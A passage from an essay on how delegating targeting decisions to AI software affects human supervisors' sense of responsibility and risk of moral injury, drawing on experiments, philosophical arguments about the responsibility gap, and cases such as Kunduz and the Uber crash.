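People may behave worse when a machine will carry out the act. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. The project involved 13 experiments and more than 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. People were more willing to cheat through the machine than to do it themselves. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do and could,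 for instance, set only a goal.

Those tasks put money at stake, not lives, but an officer who sets how certain the software must be before it nominates a truck is in a loosely similar position. She can get more targets by lowering that threshold, without ever deciding that a doubtful truck is worth hitting. Caspar's volunteers also gave more shocks when the victim couldn't tell who had made the decision. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with Köbis and Rahwan, suggests as one remedy an interface that makes it harder to hide behind the machine.

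People may act differently when they share a decision with a machine partly because they feel less responsible for it. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave less, and those who held it more responsible were more likely to involve it. People chose whether to use the AI, so it may not have caused the smaller gifts. But people with a more generous disposition were more likely to use it, so the result isn't simply due to selfish people choosing it. Perhaps people who would feel bad about keeping the money have the most reason to share the blame.

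In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that people who caused harm by delegating a task escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a person. The machine made errors as often as the human participants did and had no name, voice or face, so observers had no reason to think it a better or worse choice than a person.

This seems to contradict the bank studies, where observers put more responsibility on a human with an AI teammate. But Feier and colleagues' delegators had handed over the whole task, while the bank employee was still on the team. If the difference holds in war, observers might be more lenient toward the commander who brought the software in and put the extra blame on the lieutenant who works with it every night.

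### A single remaining option

People's sense of responsibility can change sharply when the machine leaves them nothing to choose. For *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues recruited people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone and analysed data from 274 of them. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared. An AI system had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to select an available action or reject them all.

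In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience one. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one available action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. They chose faster and more accurately, but this doesn't show better judgment, because anyone who accepted the only option nine times in a row would have got everything right.

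Two options were enough to remove the effect. People with two felt no less responsible than people with six. They were also no faster or more accurate, so the AI had probably removed mainly actions they would have avoided anyway.

Faas and colleagues give two different totals for how often participants rejected all the actions, but on either total it was less than 2 per cent of the time. They report 22 rejections in the group with one option and 11, 6 and 11 in the groups with two, four and six. These add up to 50, but elsewhere they give the total as 44. They also count the rejections out of 2,800 decisions, the number for all 280 people they recruited, although they excluded six from the analysis.

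Participants who judged themselves less responsible didn't clearly hold anyone or anything else more responsible. They held the developer about equally responsible across groups. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments of the AI didn't change either, though their results show a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. The clearest change was in how participants judged themselves. Caspar's commanders and agents didn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, and these supervisors and their machine don't seem to have done so either.

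Part of the gap between the groups may simply reflect which crash people had in mind. People with more options made more mistakes, so they had usually crashed before the last round. When they rated their responsibility for "the crash", they may have been thinking of an earlier one that a better choice would have prevented.

The participants were also civilians, probably with little experience of drones, and the task had no real consequences. Because an AI restricted the options in every group, the experiment can't show whether people would have felt the same if a human dispatcher had done it. Caspar's results suggest that they would, because someone left with a single option is in much the same position as someone under orders, whether a person or a machine removed the alternatives.

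### What makes a choice real

Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, so nobody was causally responsible for it. People with two or more options still felt more responsible than people with one, presumably because they thought another action might have worked. If so, their sense of responsibility depended on the choice they seemed to have, and a screen can present options that make no difference to the outcome.

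Devitt (2023), writing on responsibility in military human-AI teams, argues that a person can fairly be blamed only if she knows the situation, can intervene, and is free to decide for herself. Someone with bad information isn't blameworthy unless she is the reason she lacked better information. Faas and colleagues use two similar conditions, that the person's action contributed to the harm and that she understood enough about what was happening.

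The people with one option could accept or reject the AI's action, but rejecting it couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and think that is why so few people used it.

The approve-or-reject button on a targeting screen is better in this respect, because rejecting a nomination stops that strike. But the supervisor may lack a reason to reject it. The lieutenant with eighty nominations had no basis for approving the sixtieth and rejecting the sixty-first. If she had rejected a few at random as a precaution, she would probably have spared real launchers. To have a real choice, she would have needed a second image or an analyst she could telephone, and permission to hold a target for an hour while she checked it.

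She couldn't rely on her own sense of responsibility to notice that these were missing. The Belgian cadets and officers felt almost as responsible with 4 seconds to decide as with 15, though most people would hardly call a four-second choice about civilians' lives a decision.

Faas and colleagues worry that designers will exploit this by adding options that only look like choices. Their experiment didn't test that, because the AI always removed the least suitable actions first, so the second option was usually plausible. But if adding a second button is enough, an armed force could use one to make its supervisors feel fully responsible without giving them more information or time. A supervisor might then blame herself for years for deaths she could not have prevented with either button.

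## How much of the decision the supervisor still makes

Engineers have tried to measure how much a supervisor affects, on average, which targets are hit, while logicians have asked who could have prevented a particular outcome. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same officer.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer base their measure on entropy, which measures how hard an outcome is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and one that lands heads 98% of the time has an entropy of about 0.14 bits.

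Call the final action Z (strike or no strike) and the software's recommendation Y. H(Z) is the entropy of the action for someone who doesn't know what the software recommended. H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once they do know. In the simplest case, the human's share of causal responsibility is:

share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

The supervisor's share of the decision is 0 if the recommendation always settles the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action. The general version of this measure includes everything the machine sensed and calculated, as well as its final output.

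Suppose the software recommends a strike for half of the objects it examines. The supervisor overrides 2 per cent of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Half of the objects still end up as targets, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the action 98 per cent of the time, which leaves:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.02 × log₂ 0.02) − (0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.14

The supervisor's share is therefore about 0.14. At an override rate of 20 per cent, it is 0.72. The share is much larger than the override rate because even occasional overrides make the action noticeably harder to predict.

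The lieutenant's share also depends on which decisions we count. She approved all eighty nominations on her list, so if we count only those, both entropies are 0 and the share is undefined. If she had rejected one, her share would have been 1, because the software recommended all eighty and its recommendations couldn't explain why one was rejected. But suppose the software had searched 10,000 objects to find those eighty, and nobody looked at the rest. If we count all 10,000, rejecting one of the eighty would give her a share of about 0.01.

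Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person who makes the final decision. The person's share depended mainly on who was better at telling targets from non-targets. It fell below 20 per cent once the weapon was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and almost to zero when it was three times as sensitive. When the two were equally accurate, the person's share was 40 to 60 per cent if their accuracy was high and 60 to 80 per cent if it was low.

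In this model, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share of the decision. Both decide whether the strike goes ahead, but the first has to act to permit it and the second has to act to stop it. However, the model leaves out time, and the two jobs are hardly the same if the person on the loop has only two seconds to find the stop button.

The model also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and has information the machine lacks. The last assumption doesn't hold for the lieutenant, who had only the software's image.

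### Wise and random overrides

A supervisor can have a high share and still supervise badly. Suppose the software is wrong about one object in five, equally often in each direction. One supervisor telephones a scout about every object and overrides the software exactly when it is wrong, so all her decisions are right. Another overrides one recommendation in five at random. Both have a share of 0.72. But the second is right only when he leaves a correct recommendation alone (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or happens to override a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). He therefore gets 68 per cent of decisions right, while the software alone would get 80 per cent right.

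A low share can be equally misleading. In the earlier example, a supervisor who overrode one recommendation in a thousand would have a share of about 0.01, even if every override saved a family. A supervisor who always did the opposite of the recommendation would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would still predict the action perfectly. The measure shows only how well a machine's output predicts people's actions, not whether people should follow it.

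The flaw shows up in Douer and Meyer's own experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors who had to tell defective items from intact ones by the length of a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. For half the students the overlap was large, so they judged poorly. Each student worked with two programs that marked items red or green, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent.

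The researchers compared three kinds of responsibility. The theoretical share is what the model predicts for someone who uses the software as well as possible. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices. Subjective responsibility is the students' rating of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students and software | Theoretical share | Measured share | Students' own rating |
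|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judges, weak software | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judges, strong software | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judges, weak software | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judges, strong software | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The poor judges with strong software took nearly four times the share of the decision they should have. They were overconfident and would have done better to follow the red and green marks without looking at the rectangles.

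Students' ratings rose with their measured shares, but depended more on how good they thought the software was. If the same is true of supervisors, an officer who believes a salesman's praise for the software might feel less responsible for the same decisions.

In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, 30 students, all poor judges, used two strong systems to identify defective items. One system missed almost no defects but also marked 65 per cent of intact items red. With this system, the students' share of the decision was 73 per cent in theory and 85 per cent when measured. With the other, which weighed errors as the students did, their share was 12 per cent in theory and 43 per cent when measured. Software that nominates anything resembling a launcher may therefore leave the supervisor more to decide, provided she can tell which nominations are wrong.

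An average over many decisions also can't show who was responsible for a single strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two scores for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other rates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew.

Their worked example can be put in terms of a truck. One truck in five is a launcher, and the software says this is one, which raises the probability to 72 per cent. The supervisor's own view points strongly the other way and by itself would put the probability at 1 per cent. Together the two sources give 8 per cent. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a wrongful strike costs 10, and a missed launcher costs 20. The expected values are:

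- Strike: (0.08 × 10) − (0.92 × 10) = −8.4
- Hold fire: (0.92 × 10) − (0.08 × 20) = 7.6

She holds fire, and the truck turns out to be a launcher. Her decision still gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness. By the other measure, she supplied 79 per cent of the information.

This second score catches random overrides, because rejecting a well-supported target for no reason would be unreasonable. But it depends on the units used to count gains and losses. With the points above, striking the truck scores almost 0, but if every value were a hundredth as large, the same strike would score 0.85. The calculation also takes the supervisor's information as given, so the lieutenant's approval of the drilling rig would score 1 if the software was usually right, even if she should have asked for a second image.

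### Who could have prevented the strike

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, the logicians Naumov and Tao (2025) study decisions in which the parties act in turn and each knows every earlier move. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if that person could at some point have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. They call responsibility diffused when two or more parties meet this test for the same outcome. Unlike diffusion in the psychological sense, this does not require anyone to feel less responsible.

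In one of their examples, Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

Naumov and Tao prove that a process can avoid such cases only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however it unfolds, it reaches a point where one party alone can bring about any of the possible outcomes. With only two parties, one of them must have that power from the start. Any process where every party makes a real contribution will therefore leave more than one of them responsible in some cases.

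For example, an analyst might be able to drop a target or pass it to an officer, who then strikes or holds fire. If the officer strikes, either of them could have prevented it, the analyst by dropping the target and the officer by holding fire. This overlap in their control disappears only if the analyst can no longer rule out a strike. She might then choose which of two officers decides, without being able to limit the options either officer has.

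A longer approval chain works the same way. Suppose an analyst, a lieutenant and a pilot can each stop a strike. If the missile hits the well-diggers, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If a commander wanted exactly one person to be responsible for each strike, he would have to take away everyone else's power to stop it. That would make blame easier to assign but remove two chances to notice that the supposed launcher was a drilling rig. Having more than one check seems to require spreading responsibility to some extent.

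The theorem doesn't cover people who act at the same time or who don't know what others have done. For example, a pilot may never learn that an analyst typed "check?" into the chat. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. But with three or more voters, it avoids them because no single voter can guarantee the result, so by their test nobody is responsible for it.

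It also matters that the theorem covers responsibility for every outcome, good or bad. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider responsibility for only one forbidden outcome, in processes where everyone acts once in a fixed order. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and then the governor agree. If the board agrees and the governor refuses, the governor alone is responsible for the execution. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the board couldn't have guaranteed mercy when the governor might have refused, and the governor had no power once the board had refused. Responsibility for the execution isn't diffused in either case.

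A weapon with a human on the loop could have the same structure if it stopped only when an operator asked for a halt and her commander then ordered one. If she saw the mistake and said nothing, neither of them would be responsible under this definition, which is hard to accept. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition under which people are responsible if their own action made the outcome certain. Under that definition, the silent operator would be responsible.

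Under the logicians' test, the lieutenant who approved the strike on the drilling rig is fully responsible because she could have rejected it. Under the engineers' entropy measure, her share of responsibility for everything the software examined that night is zero because she never departed from its recommendations. Neither method accounts for whether she had any reason to choose differently, which matters most for blame.

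### The responsibility gap

Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. Some philosophers deny that this would be fair. *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, makes an argument about machines that go on learning:

1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict its behaviour.
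2. In principle, nobody can predict the behaviour of some learning machines.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what those machines do.

Society can then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it:

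1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the commander who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. The designers built it to make its own choices, the commander couldn't control those choices, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.
4. So nobody can justly answer for the deaths, and using such weapons is wrong.

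Matthias's first premise seems too strong. A commander may be unable to predict which nominations will be wrong and still know how many to expect. If tests show that the software misidentifies one object in twenty, a list of eighty will contain about four mistakes. If he sends out the list without any way to find them, he has taken a risk with other people's lives, much like someone who sells meat knowing that one packet in twenty is bad. He can be reckless or negligent without predicting the particular death. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, which is foreseeing harm and doing nothing to prevent it, from negligence, which is failing to consider harm that was probable.

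This reply works best when somebody has tested the software under realistic conditions. If the software then fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the commander may be neither reckless nor negligent. But people sometimes die in war through accidents that are nobody's fault, and few would call every such war unjust. Sparrow would have to show that deaths caused by autonomous weapons are different, perhaps because the armed force chose to put the decision beyond anyone's control.

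Other critics focus on who should answer for the weapon. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among many people. A court could ask separately who tested the weapon, who chose the area where it operated, and who kept it in use after the first mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new kinds of machine.

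Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough rank could volunteer in advance. A general who accepted what they call "blank check" responsibility would answer for whatever the weapon did, even if she had done nothing wrong. This would give victims someone to hold to account and might make the general more careful about using the weapon. But agreeing to be held responsible wouldn't make the deaths her fault, and a lieutenant who had approved one of the strikes could still blame herself for the people it killed.

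In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, Elke Schwarz says the responsibility gap has not been resolved in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She thinks attention has shifted to whether systems comply with the law, and warns that lawful conduct can still be wrong. Her complaint also applies to some of the replies to Sparrow, because a chain of command can always produce a responsible officer on paper.

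### The moral crumple zone

When a person approves every strike, an inquiry will nearly always find someone to blame, but it may blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame despite having had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone harms the operator and protects the system and the organisation behind it.

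Devitt illustrates the problem with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an experimental Uber car killed as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, switched back to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alert only at 0.2 seconds. The test driver, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before the impact. Uber had turned down the car's safety settings because it considered them too sensitive, and a year earlier had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

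The driver could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task that people predictably fail at, and had removed the colleague who might have helped her stay alert. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. A fair inquiry could blame her for looking away and still assign much of the responsibility to the people who designed the job.

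Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with penalties including reprimands, retraining and removal from command. The blame didn't fall only on the most junior people, since those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground. Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems of people and technology that led to the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer.

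Devitt calls people in this position "cooked apples", decent soldiers whose organisation has put them where they can't decide well. They differ from bad apples, who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt borrows from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that rules, procedures and training make likely. Crawford argues that militaries often describe deaths of the second kind as accidents or blame them on individuals.

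By that standard, the deaths of three well-diggers on a night with eighty nominations and only one image per nomination would be a failure of the organisation, whatever the lieutenant should have done. Devitt, following Crawford, treats the organisation as morally responsible in its own right. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. It can still compensate the families, change the software's threshold and give the next lieutenant fewer targets.

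Devitt proposes to look for these problems before anyone dies, by interviewing operators about each point in a decision. Interviewers would ask where the operators felt responsible, free to apply their own judgment, and able to make the decision. If a lieutenant said she felt responsible when she approved a target but had no way to check it, her commander would know what to fix. Her answers would be less useful if she trusted the software too much to notice what she was missing.

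## Whether delegation protects supervisors or harms them

A supervisor who contributes little to the choice of targets might suffer less when one turns out to be a drilling rig. Several writers conclude this, and at least one thinks it gives states a strong reason to develop autonomous weapons. Others expect delegation to injure supervisors in new ways. Both sides rely mainly on the experiences of drone crews and on imagined cases.

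### The protective argument

The case for protection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People suffer moral injury from killing because they feel responsible for it.
2. They feel less responsible when a machine takes over targeting steps.
3. Delegation doesn't make moral injury more likely in any other way.
4. So delegation reduces moral injury.

Few people claim without qualification that delegating killing to machines protects soldiers from moral injury. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in his 2018 book *Army of None* that fewer soldiers would "presumably suffer from moral injury" if machines did the killing for them. Alexander, who quotes the remark, notes that Scharre doesn't necessarily favour using such weapons. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar argue that autonomous weapons could "in principle" relieve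 soldiers of the burden of killing and so reduce their risk of moral injury. They then ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines for this reason, and whether similar solutions would work as well.

Cappuccio and colleagues treat moral injury as one kind of deterioration of character and weigh it against another, moral deskilling. A soldier who no longer makes hard moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. An officer who had lost that ability might feel no distress after a wrongful strike, and a military service that counted only cases of moral injury would count her as unharmed.

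In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen makes a more detailed case. He starts from the principle, which Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend drones, that a state fighting a just war shouldn't expose its soldiers to a risk of death it could avoid without losing capability. Riesen extends this to moral and psychological risk. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as reliably as a drone with a human crew, and spares the crew guilt and distress, the state has a strong reason to use it. He doesn't claim that this reason outweighs every objection.

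Riesen argues that sharing blame is a benefit. He imagines an air force deciding whether to bomb a house that holds three senior terrorists and three civilians. A commander could decide alone, or a panel of eleven could vote in secret. Even if the panel is no more likely to be right, Riesen prefers it, because each member would carry less of the blame for a wrong decision. He compares blame with pain. A hundred people who each feel one unit of pain are better off, he thinks, than one person who feels a hundred, because doubling a pain's intensity makes it more than twice as bad.

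Sharing a decision among several supervisors reduces the total harm from guilt only if they also divide the guilt. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the guilt. A lone commander with 11 units of guilt suffers 11², or 121, units of harm. If eleven panel members split that guilt equally, each suffers 1 unit of harm, for a total of 11. But people may not divide guilt this way. In Caspar's experiments, commanders and the people who obeyed them claimed more than 100 per cent of the responsibility between them. If each panel member felt as guilty as the lone commander, the total harm would be 11 × 121, or 1,331.

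Riesen hopes that autonomous weapons will move responsibility from young soldiers to senior officers, manufacturers and governments. That might be fairer, but it mostly changes who deserves blame, and the soldiers may still feel guilty. In a reply to a reader on the Blog of the APA, he calls it his "hunch" that sharing responsibility for a serious wrong helps protect people from PTSD and similar harm.

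### Guilt without fault

There is decent evidence that feeling responsible for a death contributes to moral injury, including the studies of guilt in Vietnam veterans and the 2026 Air Force survey. In that survey, events that made drone crews feel responsible were among those most strongly linked to moral injury scores. But the argument that delegation protects supervisors also depends on people feeling less guilty as their part in a killing shrinks, and some don't. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. He felt immense guilt, and was a psychiatric patient when the philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him in 1959. His case shows that people can feel great guilt over a small part in a killing, but a single case can't show how common this is.

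In *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury*, MacIntosh (2015) is puzzled that some soldiers feel suicidal guilt over killings that were justified or accidental. If a good justification doesn't protect them, having less responsibility may not either. One explanation MacIntosh considers is that a soldier who chose the lesser evil still had to impose an evil on somebody. Another is that children learn moral rules thoroughly but learn much less about mercy and forgiveness for people who break them. For either reason, the lieutenant who approved the strike on the drilling rig could fully agree with an inquiry that cleared her and still feel guilty.

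MacIntosh uses "moral offloading" to mean handing killing to autonomous weapons to spare soldiers' consciences. But people still have to program the weapons and order them into battle, and they may come to feel guilty themselves or be worn out by making one hard moral decision after another.

It is also uncertain how much less responsible a supervisor would feel. Cadets felt less responsible with an AI adviser than with less help, but people in the bank studies felt more responsible beside an AI than beside a human colleague. Faas and colleagues found a clear drop only when the AI left people a single option. Replacing a human analyst with software might therefore not make the supervisor feel any less responsible.

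The experiments recorded these feelings during or soon after an imagined or simulated event, but moral injury can begin years after a real one. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that many troops who fight from far away feel detached from the killing and may not come to terms with it until long after their service, if ever. MacIntosh tentatively mentions some evidence that killing by trained reflex does more moral damage than killing after deliberation, because all the moral thinking happens afterwards. If this holds for people who approve targets in ten seconds, they would still do the moral thinking, but only after they could no longer change the result.

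### Watching without control

A supervisor who feels no guilt can still suffer moral injury from what she sees. The nearest evidence comes from drone crews. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark gives three reasons why killing by drone might feel wrong to them even when it is lawful. Crews switch daily between war and home, they see the target up close on camera, and they take no physical risk, although soldiers have traditionally seen accepting that risk as part of what entitles them to kill. Enemark offers these as reasons to expect moral injury and doesn't try to measure how common it is.

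Delegation would not remove the lack of risk or the daily switch between combat and home, since a supervisor in Nevada would be as safe as a Reaper pilot and would still drive home for dinner. What she sees would depend on which steps the software performed. If it did the weeks of tracking, she might never watch the target play football with his son. If it only released the weapon, she might watch him for weeks and then have to see the missile land without having been able to stop it. Alexander describes a similar arrangement in which an operator launches a swarm of lethal drones from another continent and sees the results on a screen.

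Seeing less can also harm supervisors. Enemark thinks crews can more easily justify a strike that protects friendly troops in immediate danger than one on somebody far from any fighting. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, described how his crew tracked five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until they were asleep and killed them. He called his own part "cowardly murder". A crew watching over a patrol knows whom it is protecting, but a supervisor with eighty nominated trucks may not know which of them threatens anyone. She could therefore lose the thought that a strike protects someone, which is one of the thoughts that help drone crews live with what they do.

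*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms in crisis management, warns that jammed sensors or contradictory reports can make operators feel powerless just when they most need to act. It adds that operators can feel "tragic remorse" even when they followed every procedure and nobody holds them responsible. This warning comes from research on remote drone operators, and nobody has shown that it holds for people who supervise targeting software.

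### Betrayal and blame

When software fails, a supervisor may feel betrayed by the people who told her to trust it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests that operators who doubt the fairness of a system's criteria may come to distrust the whole organisation. Suppose targeting software nominates a vehicle only when it estimates at least a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Headquarters wants longer lists and lowers the threshold to 70 per cent without telling the lieutenant, who keeps approving nominations. When she finds out, her complaint fits Shay's definition of moral injury better than a complaint about a software fault would, because officers with legitimate authority hid a change she needed to know about.

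The Air Force survey linked betrayal to poor support from leaders, but didn't measure whether those leaders had given people bad software. Nobody appears to have studied that kind of betrayal.

In Campbell's article, Jesse Kirkpatrick worries that the service will hold supervisors responsible for what they don't control, and he connects this worry with the speed of decisions made with AI. At a conference in September 2026, Army chaplains in Europe and Africa discussed a related concern, that automated systems could leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of what they do. Jai Galliott, who co-wrote *A Taste of Armageddon*, has also suggested that operators could suffer moral injury if a system limits their ability to oversee killing in line with their own values. His two views are consistent, since autonomy might relieve a soldier who would otherwise have fired but frustrate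 one who is trying to prevent a mistake.

A supervisor who had little control has a defence against guilt, but an inquiry can still name her, and her comrades can still avoid her. She could feel ashamed in front of others without believing that she did wrong, or feel angry with the service for giving her a duty without the means to perform it. The Uber and Kunduz cases show that institutions blame individuals for failures that others helped to cause. Neither case includes a measure of moral injury, so the claim that this blame injures supervisors still rests on argument rather than data.

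In *Moral injury in modern warfare*, Braun (2026), a psychiatrist in Jerusalem, suggests that technology and fragmented chains of responsibility change how people experience responsibility and complicate moral repair, but don't create moral injury by themselves. Repair may be harder because the treatments described earlier ask people to make amends, which is difficult for an officer who can't work out what she did wrong.

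### Feeling that the machine's act is one's own

The argument that delegation protects supervisors assumes that a supervisor is separate from the weapon. Alexander thinks the two may become so entangled in a shared task that the supervisor feels responsible for whatever the weapon does, a condition he calls moral enmeshment.

Alexander bases part of his case on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools act together as a "collective". Latour writes that when a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, in the plural. Alexander applies this to a Marine and a rifle. The Marine can't control the bullet after firing, because somebody may step in the way, yet he feels responsible for whoever it hits. A company commander likewise feels responsible for what Marines do out of his sight.

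Supervising an autonomous weapon is more like commanding a company than firing a rifle, because the software, like a Marine, can pick a different man to shoot, whereas a bullet can only go astray. But officers spend years learning to see themselves as answerable for their troops, and someone who has had two weeks' training on a screen full of yellow boxes may not feel answerable for the software.

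Alexander also draws on reports about bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. The soldiers named their robots and sometimes held something like a funeral for a wrecked one. They asked repairers to mend a damaged robot's own parts so that it would stay the same robot. In rare cases, they risked their lives to protect one. These reports show that soldiers can become attached to a machine, but grief over losing a robot is different from guilt over what it did. These robots were also meant to protect their users, and a weapon might not inspire the same affection.

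Another of Alexander's sources partly counts against him. Victoria Groom and colleagues wrote that people who steer a robot may feel it is part of them, but that people respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, supervisors should identify with a weapon less as it becomes more autonomous, and might come to see it as a colleague instead. A colleague's wrongful killing can still trouble the people who sent him, but more as something they failed to prevent than as something they did.

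Alexander calls his argument a "theoretical exploration" and says that the only existing data come from drone crews. He also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the theory of enmeshment: some service members may believe that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity. They would then break their own moral code whenever they used an autonomous weapon, even if it hit only launchers.

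### The lorry driver

Philosophers call it moral luck when we rightly judge people for something that depended partly on matters beyond their control. Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver ought to feel a kind of regret that a passer-by need not feel, and we would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. David Sussman, another philosopher whom Alexander quotes, adds that everyone else should excuse the driver, but that he should resist their attempts to do so.

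Alexander extends the example to an owner riding in her self-driving car when it kills a pedestrian, and then to the supervisor of an autonomous weapon. A supervisor who approves a strike resembles the lorry driver, because the strike goes ahead through her own act. One who watches a weapon that fires by itself is more like the car's owner. A programmer who wrote part of the software two years earlier doesn't closely resemble either. Regret might be weaker in the second case than in the first, and weaker still in the third, but nobody has measured this.

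Even strong regret isn't moral injury if it fits what happened and leaves the driver able to live well. To show that delegation injures supervisors, Alexander would have to explain why their regret would become lasting shame. One possible reason is that everybody keeps telling a supervisor that the machine did it. She may then stop mentioning her regret, because nobody takes it seriously, and withdraw from the people who could have helped her. However, ordinary regret is already a problem for the argument that delegation protects supervisors, because a supervisor can still feel it when she knows she wasn't at fault.

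### More strikes for each supervisor

A supervisor's risk of moral injury depends on how many strikes she takes part in as well as on the risk from each. The numbers in this example are invented. An officer has a 0.4 per cent chance of moral injury from each strike, and the strikes are independent, so that one doesn't change the risk from the next. Her chance of getting through 50 strikes unharmed is 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of injury. New software then halves the risk from each strike but lets her handle 200 of them:

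1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Her chance of injury has risen to about 33 per cent, although each strike is half as likely to injure her. To keep it at 18 per cent, the software would have to cut the risk per strike to about a quarter of the original.

Across the armed force as a whole, the software may still reduce the number of injuries if fewer officers carry out the same number of strikes. Without it, twenty officers would carry out 50 strikes each, or 1,000 in total, and an average of 3.6 officers would suffer moral injury. With it, five officers could carry out the same 1,000 strikes, and an average of 1.6 would be injured. But the burden would fall on a smaller group, the reverse of the sharing that Riesen hopes for. If the force instead kept all twenty officers and carried out 4,000 strikes, it could expect 6.6 injuries.

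Nobody knows the real risk per strike. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* cites estimates that about 5 to 25 per cent of soldiers develop shame, guilt, anger or a sense of betrayal after deployment. The invented 18 per cent falls within that range, so it isn't absurd, but the estimates cover soldiers who had many different experiences.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If an officer learns that the software has been mistaking drilling rigs for launchers since March, she may begin to doubt two hundred approvals at once. People also differ in how vulnerable they are. If half the officers were immune and the rest ran twice the average risk, the chances of 18 and 33 per cent would fall to 17 and 28. MacIntosh thinks moral injury probably depends on the dose, with more exposure making it both more likely and more severe. If so, 200 strikes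 could be more dangerous than the formula suggests.

### Whether someone ought to bear the burden

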